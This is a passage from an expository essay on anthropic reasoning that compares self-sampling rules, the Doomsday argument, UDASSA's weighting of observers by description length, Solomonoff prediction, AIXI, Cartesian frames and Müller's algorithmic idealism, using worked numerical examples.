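The coin case shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that the reference class also includes K outsiders, who exist however the coin lands. You know that you are not one of them. Your chance of being drawn as someone in the rooms is 1/(K + 1) on heads and 2/(K + 2) on tails, so before you know your room number, SSA gives heads a probability of

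(K + 2)/(3K + 4).

This is 1/2 with no outsiders, 2/5 with two, and close to 1/3 with a billion. After you learn that you are in room 1, the probability is (K + 2)/(2K + 3), which falls from 2/3 towards 1/2 as K grows. SSA's answers therefore approach SIA's as the number of outsiders grows, although the outsiders have nothing to do with the coin. Neal gets 2/5 by adding a Prince who sleeps beside Beauty and wakes on both days regardless of the coin. He argues that Beauty has to include the Prince's awakenings in her reference class, because otherwise the two of them would disagree about the coin even when both are awake and have shared all their information. FIC has the same selection factor, so its answers change in the same way.

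SIA doesn't have this problem, because C(w) cancels as long as the reference class includes everyone who could have had your data. But SIA strongly favors cosmological theories that predict large populations, and critics object to this with the example of the presumptuous philosopher.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, and he allows different observer-moments to use different classes. Someone who knows they are in room 1 could use a class that excludes everyone who is still wondering which room they are in. Their credence in heads would then be 1/2 both before and after they saw the number. He argues that the later observer-moment has lost information as well as gained it, since it can no longer truly think "I don't know my room yet". Ordinary conditioning only adds information, so in his view it doesn't have to apply here.

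Neal objects that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while the choice of a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. It seems absurd to him that such a judgement should affect beliefs about matters of fact.

Brewer and colleagues reply that the problem arises only because the calculation uses population sizes. For Alice from Wales, the likelihood is the Welsh fraction f = N_Wales/(N_Wales + N_USA). This likelihood raised her credence that Wales is the larger country to 3/4.

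Enlarging the reference class to the United Kingdom and North America changes the denominator to N_UK + N_NA. The new fraction is the share of this larger population that lives in Wales or the USA, multiplied by the same factor f, the Welsh share of those two countries' combined population. The paper concludes that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question.

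This works if the additional factor is independent of f in the prior. Suppose instead that Alice knows the USA has 2 million inhabitants, a billion people live elsewhere, and Wales has either 1 million or 4 million, with equal probability. If the reference class consists of Wales and the USA, the likelihoods are 1/3 and 2/3, so the probability that Wales is larger than the USA is 2/3. If it includes everybody, the ratio of the likelihoods is almost exactly 1 to 4, so the probability is about 4/5. Both calculations use the same facts, and both classes contain everyone the question is about.

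Changing to fractions doesn't make the two answers agree. If Wales has more people, the two countries also make up a larger share of the world, so the additional factor carries information about f. Brewer and colleagues recognise that such quantities are often dependent, and they give the correction for a dependent prior in an appendix. Someone who uses the smaller reference class never includes the factor that needs correcting. Changing coordinates therefore moves the problem into the prior, where one has to decide whether the fractions or the population sizes are independent. Alice knows the number of Americans and the number of people elsewhere, so for her the fractions can't be independent.

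In the same paper, people born in Monaco who start with a uniform prior over the fractions calculate a 3/4 probability that Monaco has more people than the USA. Brewer and colleagues accept this as ordinary bad luck, because any statistical method is sometimes applied to an unrepresentative sample, and few people are born in Monaco. They note that in anthropic problems, unlike in ordinary statistics, other people actually have the data that you might have had.

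### The Doomsday argument

The rules disagree sharply about humanity's future. In Neal's version of the *Doomsday argument*, you are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose there will be either 10^11 humans in total or, if our descendants settle the galaxy, 10^14, and you initially consider both equally probable. Under SSA, the chance of having your birth rank is one in 10^11 in the first case and one in 10^14 in the second. Your low rank therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000 in favour of the smaller total, and the probability of settling the galaxy falls from 1/2 to about 0.001.

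SIA cancels this shift because it first multiplies the probability of the larger total by 1,000. FNC produces no shift, because exactly one human has your birth rank in either case, and the chance that this person also has your other memories doesn't depend on how many people are born later.

Brewer and colleagues side with SSA. If N is the total number of humans and k is Alice's birth rank, their likelihood is ε/N when N is at least k, and zero otherwise. They argue that a larger population does not cancel the 1/N by giving Alice more chances to exist, because her rank is part of her definition, so only one position in the sequence of births could be hers. Leaving the rank out of the definition would give N possible positions and a likelihood of Nε · 1/N = ε, but learning the rank would then multiply this by 1/N.

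They describe the effect as mild and expect strong evidence about the future to outweigh it. The effect is mild when the totals under consideration are similar, but in Neal's example it is a factor of 1,000, and evidence that strong about the next few thousand years is hard to get.

Neal tests the argument by applying it to the past. An asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia Island, on the opposite side of the Earth from the point of impact, so you will be the last human to die. By the same reasoning, you should suspect that far fewer people have lived than historians believe, and that somebody faked the population statistics. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference but point out that people know much more about the past than about the future, so the factor 1/N would hardly change their beliefs. They add that a survivor could rarely know that she was the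 last. Their reply addresses the practical worry, but it does not explain why your place in the order of deaths should be evidence about medieval populations at all, which is what Neal doubts.

The result also depends on the reference class. Brewer and colleagues show that Alice can apply the argument to both *Homo sapiens* and the whole genus *Homo*, each time using a factor of one over the total population. Her birth rank is higher in a broader class, so the forecast for that class is more optimistic.

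Suppose she also knows of 10^14 intelligent beings on other planets and still wants to know how many humans there will be. If the class includes only humans, the probability of 10^14 humans is about 0.001, as before. If it also includes the other beings, the two possible totals are 1.001 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^14, and that probability rises to about 1/3. By the standard of Brewer and colleagues, the class of all humans should have been large enough, because it contains everyone the question is about.

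### Which systems are observers?

Taking all observers as the class would avoid the choice between humans and a wider group, but it would require knowing which physical systems are observers. Neal asks whether the other great apes count, and whether research into their ability to learn language should therefore change our estimate of humanity's chances of settling the galaxy. Brewer and colleagues use "conscious observers" as their class when estimating how common life is, and deliberately leave the term vague because they expect its exact boundary to matter little.

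The boundary between observers and non-observers can matter even with two rooms. Suppose that on tails the machine puts a computer in room 2 that runs a detailed simulation of a human brain. If the computer is an observer, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3 before you know your room. If it isn't, there is one observer on either outcome, and SIA gives 1/2. SSA gives 1/2 in both cases at first, but after you learn that you are in room 1, it gives 2/3 if the computer counts and 1/2 if it doesn't.

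FNC doesn't use a reference class, but it requires you to decide whether anyone else has your memories. If the computer stores a record of everything you remember, you need to know whether storing the record amounts to having the experience. The translation E(i, w) in the formula represents the answer, which you can't get by conditioning on your own memories.

One could treat the boundary as unknown and use one's own case as evidence about it. Brewer and colleagues do this when they say that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings. Solipsism, on which you are the only conscious being, fits this evidence best. But the evidence is too weak to make solipsism probable without a favourable prior, which the rule doesn't provide.

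Deciding who is an observer doesn't settle how much each one counts. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom suggests measuring observer-moments in subjective time, so that a mind running on a faster computer would have more of them per second than a similar mind on a slower one. He also allows larger weights for observer-moments that are clearer, more intense or richer in information. Any of these choices would change q, and applying it would require knowing something about the experiences.

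*Antropocentric Bias* argues that anthropic reasoning must either confront the problem of consciousness explicitly or become redundant. "Redundant" is too strong for the coin case with two ordinary people in the rooms, where all four rules give definite answers. But if room 2 contains a computer, none of the rules can be applied until someone decides whether the computer is an observer and what it experiences.

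## Pricing an observer's location by the length of its description

One can weight observers by the universal prior instead of counting them. Under this prior, each additional bit halves a program's weight. If this also applies to the bits of the program that locates an observer's data, observers whose data can be located by a shorter program get more weight.

### Theories that include the observer

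Hutter came to this idea from the counting program, which prints every possible history but predicts nothing until someone adds the position of the true history. He finds a milder version of the problem in the history of astronomy. Young children who think they are the centre of the world have coordinates (0, 0, 0) and need no information to locate themselves. In a model centred on the Earth, each child is one of billions of people, and in a model centred on the Sun, the Earth is also one of eight planets. These larger models eventually made better predictions, but people needed more information to locate themselves in them.

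Hutter therefore compares what he calls complete theories, each of which combines a world program p with a location program s. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, he selects the one with the smallest total length:

ℓ(p) + ℓ(s)

A theory makes predictions for an observer only if it outputs that observer's data, so s is as necessary as p. Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, must therefore apply to both programs together. This rules out the counting program, which needs an enormous s. In a companion paper, *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, Hutter claims that including the observer's location is both necessary and sufficient to keep a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing.

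The rule can favour a world in which the observer is harder to find. Suppose the data are the astronomical tables available in 1600, which record the sky as seen from Earth. An Earth-centred model produces these tables almost directly, while a Sun-centred model needs an extra conversion of coordinates in s. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the rule would still favour the Sun-centred one if its laws saved more bits in p than the conversion added to s.

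Hutter estimates that one person's location can be described in about 111 bits. Giving the Sun's place in a list of all the stars that have ever existed, sorted by age, takes about 75 bits. Choosing the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and choosing one person from 7 billion takes 33. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 characters, or perhaps a tenth of that in its shortest form. Even the shorter program would be about 16,000 bits long, so the location would add less than one percent. However, the 111 bits only cover positions in lists. A program that starts from raw physical data also needs code to identify stars, planets and people before it can list them, and Hutter doesn't include the length of that code. He mentions that one could give the observer's coordinates in space and time instead, which would take somewhat more bits.

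He also gives a reason why shorter programs should be more probable. His *universal self-sampling assumption* is that you are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some maximum length. Extra bits after the end of a program don't change what it does, so a short program is the beginning of many longer strings. Of all 20-bit strings, 1,024 begin with a given 10-bit program, but only 128 begin with a 13-bit one. If all the strings are equally likely, the shorter program is eight times as likely to run.

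Hutter points out that his assumption, unlike SSA, doesn't require a definition of an observer, because it samples from programs. But his proof covers only an observer who sees the whole universe, in which case s isn't needed. For ordinary observers, he adds the assumption that s is random too. One can count pairs of programs in the same way as single programs, but the claim that you are a random draw from them is an assumption, just as it is in SSA.

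### UDASSA

Hutter's rule selects a single pair of programs. He notes that in theory the shortest program can make bad predictions, but that keeping all the programs that fit and weighting them by length avoids this. Members of an internet mailing list had already applied such a weighting to observer-moments. The computer engineer Wei Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, had invited them to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist.

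That June, Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, listed four candidate weightings. One gives each observer-moment the full universal prior of its world, as in SIA. Another divides that prior by the number of observer-moments in the world, as in SSA. Dai immediately rejected the SIA-like version, because very short programs that merely count contain so many observer-moments that they would dominate everything else. Both the SIA-like and SSA-like versions also fail if a world contains infinitely many observer-moments. The other two weightings apply the universal prior directly to the bit string that encodes an observer-moment, or to the programs that print this string. These two give the same probabilities for what you are observing now.

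This direct approach became known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution" (another name for the universal prior) and "absolute self-selection assumption". In *UD + ASSA*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2005) summed it up as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", where *measure* means weight under the universal prior. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the researcher Paul Christiano reinvented the idea in April 2011 and then credited Dai. In his post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano applies the complexity prior directly to experiences. He contrasts this with the usual procedure, which selects a universe by its complexity and then needs a separate rule for the observers in it. If his brain exists in a simple universe, he expects the shortest description of his thoughts to describe that universe and then point to the brain.

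One can write the weight of an experience e as

m(e) = Σ 2^-(ℓ(p) + ℓ(s))

where the sum runs over all pairs of a world program p and a location program s that together produce e. In the formula for P(w, i | e), the world's credence P(w) is then 2^-ℓ(p), and the candidate's weight q(i, w) is 2^-ℓ(s), up to a common factor.

Suppose the program for Bob and Sally's world has 100 bits, Bob's location program has 10 and Sally's has 13. If we ignore all longer programs, seeing red has a weight of 2^-110 and seeing blue has a weight of 2^-113. Seeing red is therefore eight times as likely as seeing blue, so its probability is 8/9. The 100 bits for the world cancel out, so the length of the world's program doesn't affect the result.

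Because m(e) is a sum, copies increase the weight. If the world contained eight identical Sallys, each with her own 13-bit location program, red and blue would be equally likely. Finney states that even exact copies add weight.

The method also works for infinitely many observers if the location programs are prefix-free, because their weights then add up to at most 1. Equal weights can't add up to 1, because their sum is infinite if each weight is positive and zero if each is zero. In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* (1999), Dai concludes that nobody can be equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers.

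### Does the shortest program contain a world?

The division into p and s depends on two further assumptions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the location program a claw, states them separately:

- **Work tape assumption.** The shortest programs that output your data make the machine simulate a world and then extract the data of an observer in it.
- **Input tape assumption.** These two jobs occupy separate stretches of the program, so one can hold the world part fixed and compare the lengths of the location parts.

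Finney supported the work tape assumption by arguing that a program that stored an observer-moment directly would have to contain all of the observer-moment's data, probably gigabytes or more. He estimated that about 300 bits are enough to specify a brain-sized region of the visible universe, and that the entire location program might take fewer than 1,000 bits.

Carlsmith finds this plausible but inconclusive. Storing the data and simulating a world are the two methods that come to mind first, but there may be many other ways to compute the same bits. For Bob, who always sees red, "print 1 for ever" is shorter than both. Carlsmith also suspects that it begs the question to argue that we do live in an external world and that Solomonoff's method converges on the truth, since the issue is whether the method would describe us as living in one. A program could also predict all of our data correctly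 without simulating anything we would recognise as a world.

He is more doubtful about the input tape assumption, because a program may be shorter if it uses the same bits to describe the world and to locate the observer. Suppose a world has a 100-bit program, and the coordinates of a typical place in it also take 100 bits. At one place, the coordinates happen to be identical to the world's program. If the instruction "use the world program as coordinates" takes 10 bits, an observer there is 2^90 times as likely as an observer at a typical place. One can't find this difference by looking only at the parts of the programs that specify location.

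If either assumption fails, your data still have a universal prior, but that prior may no longer split into a credence for the world and a weight for the observer. Christiano seems willing to accept this. He told Carlsmith that he doesn't endorse the two-part picture in any straightforward sense, and that he applies the complexity prior to his subjective state rather than to centred worlds.

One can also move the boundary between the description of the world and the description of the observer's location. Hutter considers a fixed program that runs every computable universe. To find our universe in its output, one must specify our universe's own program p, so p becomes part of the location. The total length increases only by a constant, the length of the fixed program and of the instructions for reading its output. There is then only one world, so the credence P(w) is 1, the weighting of locations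 determines all the other credences, and discovering a law of physics means discovering where you are. Since the total lengths hardly change, the same weights are compatible with either choice of boundary.

The boundary also moves when physics involves chance. If quantum events have random outcomes, Hutter adds a third term to the length, the number of bits needed to specify the observed outcomes given their probabilities. A thousand fair coin tosses add 1,000 bits. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs in some branch, so the location program must specify which branch you are in. Finney considered this a serious and unsolved problem because he feared that an observer-moment might fill such a tiny fraction of the branches that locating it would take more bits than storing its data directly. He was reluctant to reject many worlds on such speculative grounds, and a world with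 a single history would need a program for generating random numbers, which he found ugly.

### Favoured observers

The most noticeable consequence is that, of several equally real people with identical experiences, you are more likely to be one with a short location program. Carlsmith calls this *soul magnetism*.

He illustrates this with programs written in three symbols: 0, 1 and a stop mark. Each additional symbol divides a program's weight by three. Suppose you wake up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other awakening, and the shortest location program gives the room number in binary. The number 2 is 10 in binary, one digit longer than 1, so you are three times as likely to be in room 1. You are then offered a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. At probabilities of 75% and 25%, your expected gain is $22.50 − $17.50 = $5. But you reason the same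 way and accept at both awakenings, so you always lose $40 in total. Carlsmith doesn't believe he would find himself in room 1 three times out of four.

In an example from the *UDASSA* wiki page, the coordinates of your brain may become easier or harder to describe as you walk around a park, so the weights of your observer-moments rise and fall. You don't notice the change because your experiences don't become any more or less vivid.

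Defenders can point out that some inequality in probability is unavoidable if there are infinitely many observers. In an endless row of occupied rooms, Carlsmith's code gives room 1 a probability of 1/3, rooms 2 and 3 each 1/9, the next four rooms each 1/27, and so on, for a total of 1. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are a million rooms or infinitely many. Conditioning on being in one of the rooms raises the probability of the infinite row only from 0.5 to about 0.5001, because the rooms beyond the first million have so little weight. SIA would make you certain of the infinite row but could not spread your credence over its rooms.

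Carlsmith grants this advantage, but it doesn't explain why two people in a finite world should have unequal weights. One could use equal weights whenever the number of observers is finite, but then the relative probability of rooms 1 and 2 would depend on whether the row of rooms ever ends, and he objects to that too.

Perhaps the true location programs differ less than room numbers do, so the inequalities are small. Carlsmith replies that each additional observer would then count almost fully, and UDASSA would favor large populations nearly as much as SIA does. The steep decline in weight prevents that preference.

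Some supporters regard the weights as degrees of concern, not probabilities. Dai has gone back and forth between interpreting the measure as how much an observer-moment exists and as how much he cares about it. On the second interpretation, nobody needs to believe that a soul is likelier to end up in room 1. But room 10 has a four-digit binary number, so under Carlsmith's code you would have to care 27 times as much about the person in room 1 as about the one in room 10. Carlsmith compares this to caring more about people with green hats, which is consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone should do it.

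### Why the verdicts are hard to calculate

Room numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows what the shortest location program for a real observer looks like. In the coin case from the previous section, where heads creates one observer in room 1 and tails creates observers in rooms 1 and 2, three plausible programs give three different results:

| How the program locates an observer | Heads, room unknown | Heads, after "room 1" |
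|---|---|---|
| Same length for all three candidates | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Room number in Carlsmith's code | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| One bit for the coin and, on tails, another for the room | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The first row matches SIA and the last matches SSA. The wiki page considers both for Sleeping Beauty and doesn't decide between them. Carlsmith reaches the SSA values differently, using a location program that picks a random member of a reference class. We would have to know which of these programs is shortest to tell which counting rule UDASSA supports.

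If all three candidates have exactly the same experience, the universal prior assigns that experience a single number, m(e), which does not determine a probability for heads. To get one, we must split the sum m(e) into programs that simulate heads and programs that simulate tails. This is possible only if the programs in the sum do simulate such worlds.

Finney accepts that the universal prior is not computable but thinks approximations are good enough in practice. This is too optimistic for probabilities of location, because someone may always find a shorter program, and one three bits shorter than expected changes the odds by a factor of eight.

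A possible defence is that people never carry out ideal Bayesian reasoning either, yet still find it a useful standard. Carlsmith thinks the cases differ, because a rough calculation of what a negative Covid test means has the same structure as the full calculation, whereas a guess about the shortest location program is not a simplified version of anything. He also considers a more modest policy, in which people who can't tell which of ten similar observers the prior favours treat all ten alike. This is sensible, but the equal weights come from a principle of indifference, not from the universal prior. The policy also doesn't settle the case of infinitely many observers, or the choice between heads and tails.

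### Anticipating your next experience

UDASSA weights observer-moments but doesn't connect them into lives. Dai makes this objection with a case of repeated copying. You are copied at time 0, and the copy is copied at time 1. At time 2, three people remember being you, and one of them is the original. Should you expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3?

If the three observer-moments at time 2 have equal weights, your chance of being the original seems to be 1/3. But if you take the copying one step at a time, you have a 1/2 chance of being the original after the first step, and nothing happens to the original after that. UDASSA supplies the weights of the observer-moments at each time, and these are compatible with both answers. Dai had noticed the gap in 1998. He wrote that "I will observe X" requires a separate theory of identity, which says which later observer-moments belong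 to you. He added that such probabilities are not really predictions because nobody can get evidence about them, since at any moment you have only your current experience and your memories.

One remedy is to compare the measures of your successors, the later observer-moments that continue your present one. In an exchange that Finney quotes in *RE: Copies Count* (2005), Stathis Papaioannou applies this to a teleporter that sends a traveller to both Washington and Moscow. If 90% of the successors' measure is in Moscow, the traveller should expect to wake up there with 90% probability. The remedy is incomplete because it doesn't specify how far ahead a successor may be. In Dai's case, the comparison gives 1/2 if each step has its own successors and 1/3 if everyone at time 2 is a direct successor of the person at time 0.

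A strict follower of UDASSA can choose actions using only the distribution over observer-moments, without linking the moments to each other. Dai came to think that this distribution was the wrong quantity for decisions. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he describes a situation in which UDASSA gives him a probability of 0.91 that he is in the universe with a "0" up, so "yes" seems the better guess. But he would answer "no", because that would provide for his survivors in nine times as many universes, and the number of copies of him in each universe makes no difference to the outcome he cares about. He later gave up UDASSA for updateless decision theory, which evaluates policies instead of assigning probabilities of location.

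### What the machine decides

Finney responds to worries about the choice of machine by arguing that the universal prior is *dominant*, meaning it is within a constant factor of any other computable distribution and of the universal priors of other machines. But a constant factor can easily reverse a verdict about Bob and Sally.

Adding three rules to any universal machine gives a new one. If a program begins with 00, the new machine simulates Bob and Sally's world and extracts Sally's data. If it begins with 01000, the machine does the same for Bob. If it begins with twenty 1s, the machine runs the rest of the program on the old machine. The new machine is still universal, because it can run any of the old machine's programs with 20 extra bits. Sally's code has 2 bits and Bob's has 5, and all the old programs together contribute at most 2^-20. Sally is now about eight times as likely as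 Bob, instead of the other way round. Other codes would produce almost any odds.

Few people would call this machine natural, but nobody has a definition of "natural" precise enough to exclude a difference of three bits. Preferring one machine to another because it is more natural would also be an additional principle.

Every choice of machine also excludes some worlds. A halting oracle is a device that always correctly reports whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can simulate one. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, notes that the universal prior gives such devices probability zero, so one shouldn't base a theory of the multiverse on it unless one is certain that they can't exist. Moshe Looks, in a reply in the thread *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), points out that a device that works only for programs up to a certain size could still have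 a positive probability. Any finite set of tests is compatible with such a device, so someone using the universal prior could predict the results well without ever believing in a true oracle.

UDASSA is thus a bridging rule in its own right, and the choice of machine mostly determines its weights. It handles selection better than SSA does in one respect. Adding outsiders to the reference class changes SSA's probability of heads in the coin case, but it doesn't change the lengths of the programs that locate the people in the rooms. Dai gave this lower sensitivity to the definition of an observer as an advantage of the direct approach, though the definition still matters somewhat. Finney admits that his principle seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, since both are information objects with a measure of their own. He therefore considers only objects similar to us in nature and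 complexity, but this restriction is itself a selection and doesn't follow from the universal prior. Similar questions arise about quarks, which may be easier to locate than people, and about computers with thicker wires.

Putting the data in the right format requires a translation from physical states to experiences. Finney assumes that someone can record a brain's pattern of activity, reduce it to what matters for the experience, and write it as a string. In Bob and Sally's world, 1 stands for red and 0 for blue. Suppose the machine also has a 12-bit location program that reads Bob's colours in reverse and prints 0 when he sees red. The weight of a string of zeros is then 2^-12 from Bob plus 2^-13 from Sally, leaving out the factor for the world. The probability of seeing red falls from 8/9 to 8/11. If you see blue, you are twice as likely to be Bob as Sally, even though Bob sees red. Excluding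 the reversed program requires specifying which physical states go with which experiences, and the program's length doesn't determine that.

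## Starting from the stream of experience

The rules discussed so far help someone with a description of a world find an observer in it. A *Cartesian framework* avoids this search by starting with the observer's data. The reasoner is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. The framework is named after René Descartes, who considered his own thinking more certain than anything outside it.

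Bob takes the colours he has seen as given and asks only which colour comes next. He spreads his credence over programs that print strings beginning with his data. He doesn't need to know whether a program's output belongs to Bob or to Sally, so he never has to ask which observer he is. Unlike UDASSA, which weights single observer-moments, this approach treats the data as one string that grows over time.

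### Predicting one string

The best-known method of this kind is Solomonoff prediction, which uses the universal prior. Sterkenburg explains that one can also write this prior as a weighted average of hypotheses about the data, each of which gives a probability for the next bit. After each observation, one multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that observation. Suppose "always red" starts with weight 1/4 and "a fair coin decides between red and blue" with 1/8. After Bob has seen red three times, the weights are 1/4 and 1/64. If these are the only two hypotheses, the probability of red next is about 0.97.

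A convergence theorem limits how wrong these predictions can be. Let μ be the true source of the data, which may involve chance, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 1, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over all time is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The argument has three steps:

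1. The true source has a weight of at least 2^-K(μ) in the average. The universal prior therefore gives every string at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it.
2. Suppose a predictor pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits whenever it gave probability p to the bit that came up. Its total penalty is then −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole string. By step 1, Solomonoff's predictor pays at most K(μ) bits more than someone who knows μ, whatever the string.
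3. In each step, the expected extra penalty is at least 2/ln 2 times the squared error. The squared errors can therefore add up to no more than (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

If the source has a 100-bit program, the bound is about 35. The average number of times the prediction is off by 0.1 or more is then at most about 3,500, however long Bob lives.

This does much of what a bridging rule would otherwise do. Suppose Bob's data come from a physical world with a 100-bit program, and his location program, including the translation, has 10 bits. Together they form a single source of about 110 bits, and the bound rises from 35 to 38. Bob doesn't have to choose a translation beforehand, because the average already includes every computable way of getting from the physics to his data. Those that make wrong predictions lose weight. The right one adds a fixed number of bits to the source, regardless of the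 amount of data.

The theorem requires that some program generates the data, and it doesn't specify when the errors will occur, so they could all be in Bob's future.

### Adding actions

Bob can also act, and Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to this case with an idealised agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions so far and print percepts. AIXI discards the programs that contradict the percepts it has received and weights the others by their length, as in the universal prior. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to a planning horizon, assuming it will choose the same way later.

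Such an agent can make accurate predictions without having an identifiable body. One program may read Bob's data from his retina, and another from a point further along his optic nerve. If both print the same string, no observation can distinguish them, and only their lengths can favour one over the other. Some programs, such as "print 1 for ever", contain no body.

AIXI has a related problem with damage to its body. It can learn that its percepts go dark when something hits its camera, but it can't represent the destruction of the computer that calculates its choices, because in all its hypotheses the actions come from outside the simulated world. The next section discusses embedded variants of AIXI, which are meant to correct this.

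Some programs print a string x and then stop, so the universal prior of x is larger than the priors of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 combined. Some researchers interpret the difference as the chance that the data end, which could represent the observer's death. Sterkenburg asks why one wouldn't simply encode such an ending in the string itself, if binary strings are supposed to be able to represent everything. Bob could never test the interpretation of the difference as a chance of death, because no data he has received include his own death.

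Copying conflicts with the assumption that the data have one true source. After the machine duplicates Freya, her string has two continuations, blue and green, and neither is the true one. The limit on penalties from step 2 still holds for both. If the duplication is repeated n times, there are 2^n notebooks. On each notebook, the total penalty of Solomonoff's predictor is at most a fixed number of bits more than that of a fair-coin predictor, which always gives blue and green equal probability. On the notebook that contains only blue, it is also at most a fixed number of bits more than that of a predictor that is always certain of blue. The fair-coin predictor has the lowest average penalty over all the notebooks only if every notebook counts equally, which is the principle of indifference again.

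### Who is the agent?

AIXI's designer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins. *Cartesian frames*, which Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors developed in 2020 and 2021, make this decision explicit. A frame is a table in which each row is an option of the agent, each column is a possible environment, and each cell contains the world that results from the two.

Suppose a lamp is either red or blue, and Bob can raise his hand or keep it down. One frame for this situation is:

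| Bob's option | Lamp is red | Lamp is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Always up | red, up | blue, up |
| Always down | red, down | blue, down |
| Up only if red | red, up | blue, down |
| Up only if blue | red, down | blue, up |

A fact is *observable* in a frame if the agent can make any choice depend on it. More precisely, for any two options a and b, there must be a third option that leads to the same world as a whenever the fact holds and to the same world as b whenever it doesn't. In this table, "the lamp is red" is observable. Without the last two rows, the table would still contain the same four worlds, but the fact would no longer be observable, because Bob couldn't combine "always up" with "always down".

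By this definition, nobody can observe a fact that they fully control. If "my hand is up" were observable, Bob would have an option that acts like "always down" if his hand is up and like "always up" if it is down. Any world this option led to would contradict itself.

The set of worlds doesn't determine the frame. From the same worlds, one can make a table for Sally, with her options as rows and Bob's behaviour as part of the columns, or a table for half of Bob's brain. Choosing the rows therefore performs the selection. It also performs part of the translation, because the options in the table determine which facts are observable, but the table doesn't describe what seeing red is like. Frames contain no probabilities, so they don't supply a weighting.

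The framework also can't express Freya's question if its cells contain ordinary worlds. Every world in which the machine duplicates her contains both rooms, so "My room is green" doesn't distinguish between these worlds and can't be an observable fact in the table. We could put centred worlds in the cells, but then we would have to decide which Freya to mark as the centre.

### Chances without a world

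Solomonoff prediction and AIXI are methods for reasoning about an environment that really exists. The physicist Markus Müller drops the assumption that such an environment exists. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019), published in *Quantum* in 2020, postulates only that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. These chances depend only on the observer's own state, which Müller models as a finite string of bits.

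Müller distinguishes the chance that an observer will experience something next from the observer's beliefs about it. In his example, a small insect is crawling over the edge of a table. Its state includes everything in its nervous system, so there may be a high chance that it will experience falling next, even if it isn't aware of the edge and can't form beliefs about it.

He chose the universal prior because he wanted to avoid relying on arbitrary assumptions or known facts of physics. He compares mathematics to an urn full of strings, from which one draws a string by describing it. A string of a million zeros is easy to describe, so it is easier to draw than many much shorter strings.

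*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller 2024) splits the single postulate into two. The first is that there is a set of *self states*, the patterns that one can be at a given moment, and that a self state determines everything there is to say about an agent at that moment. The second is that the next self state is random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign. Only a tiny fraction of these patterns describe anything like a conscious observer. According to *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), "You are an unembedded pattern", and your brain represents this pattern but is not you.

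The *bit model* is the simplest version. Its self states are all the finite binary strings, and a string x always changes into x followed by 0 or x followed by 1. The chances are those of Solomonoff prediction, rescaled to add up to 1. For example, suppose the universal prior gives x followed by 0 one half of the value of x, and gives x followed by 1 three tenths of it. The remaining fifth belongs to programs that stop, and rescaling turns one half and three tenths into 5/8 and 3/8. The self state therefore always has a successor, so experience cannot end in death, by construction. *Law without law* discusses this consequence as "subjective immortality".

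Müller needs to show that these chances agree with physics in ordinary cases. He imagines recording the state of the Earth's surface as a grid of tiny cubes and giving this record to scientists with enormous computing power. The record would include fossils, astronomical photographs and physics textbooks, so the scientists could probably work out the relevant laws and predict the Earth's next state. The convergence theorem makes this precise for any source of data that follows computable laws. Müller's new claim is that this prediction gives the actual chances of what happens next if you are the state in the record.

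### Why there seems to be a world

Because the theory doesn't start with an external world, it has to explain why there seems to be one. Müller explains this with a result he calls inverse Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction ordinarily assumes that a source μ generates the data and shows that the universal prior learns to predict it. Müller instead assumes that the universal prior generates the data, and shows that, for every computable source μ, your chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^-K(μ).

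This follows from step 1 of the earlier argument. Solomonoff's predictions converge to those of μ on a set of infinite strings that has probability 1 under μ. The universal prior gives any such set at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so this set has a probability of at least 2^-K(μ) under the universal prior.

When this convergence happens, you can predict your experiences as if a program for μ were computing them. The program starts in a simple state and follows simple rules. It may compute much more than your own data, such as a brick whose fall on your foot explains your pain. Müller thinks this describes well what people mean by an external world, but he doesn't claim that a machine actually runs the program.

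The theorem favours simple worlds, since a source with a shorter program has a higher guaranteed probability. But for a 100-bit source, the guaranteed probability is only 2^-100. Each bound applies to one source, and the bounds as stated don't show that an observer will probably end up in some simple world. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) calls it premature to claim that the approach has proved the emergence of the complete physical world we observe.

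Müller notes in a footnote that the program for the source μ has to include a location program, as in UDASSA, because μ produces one observer's data. Bob's bound is therefore again eight times Sally's, but Müller doesn't interpret this as a higher chance of being Bob, because on his view nobody is located in a world.

### Sharing a world with other people

Suppose your chances have converged to those of a simple world, and you see your friend Bob in it. Müller's postulate gives the chances of what Bob will experience next, based on the pattern in his brain. The laws of your world give the probabilities of what you will see happen to that brain. Ordinary physics doesn't need to distinguish these two sets of probabilities, but in Müller's theory they could differ. Bob could then see a dark sky while you watched him appear to enjoy the sunrise.

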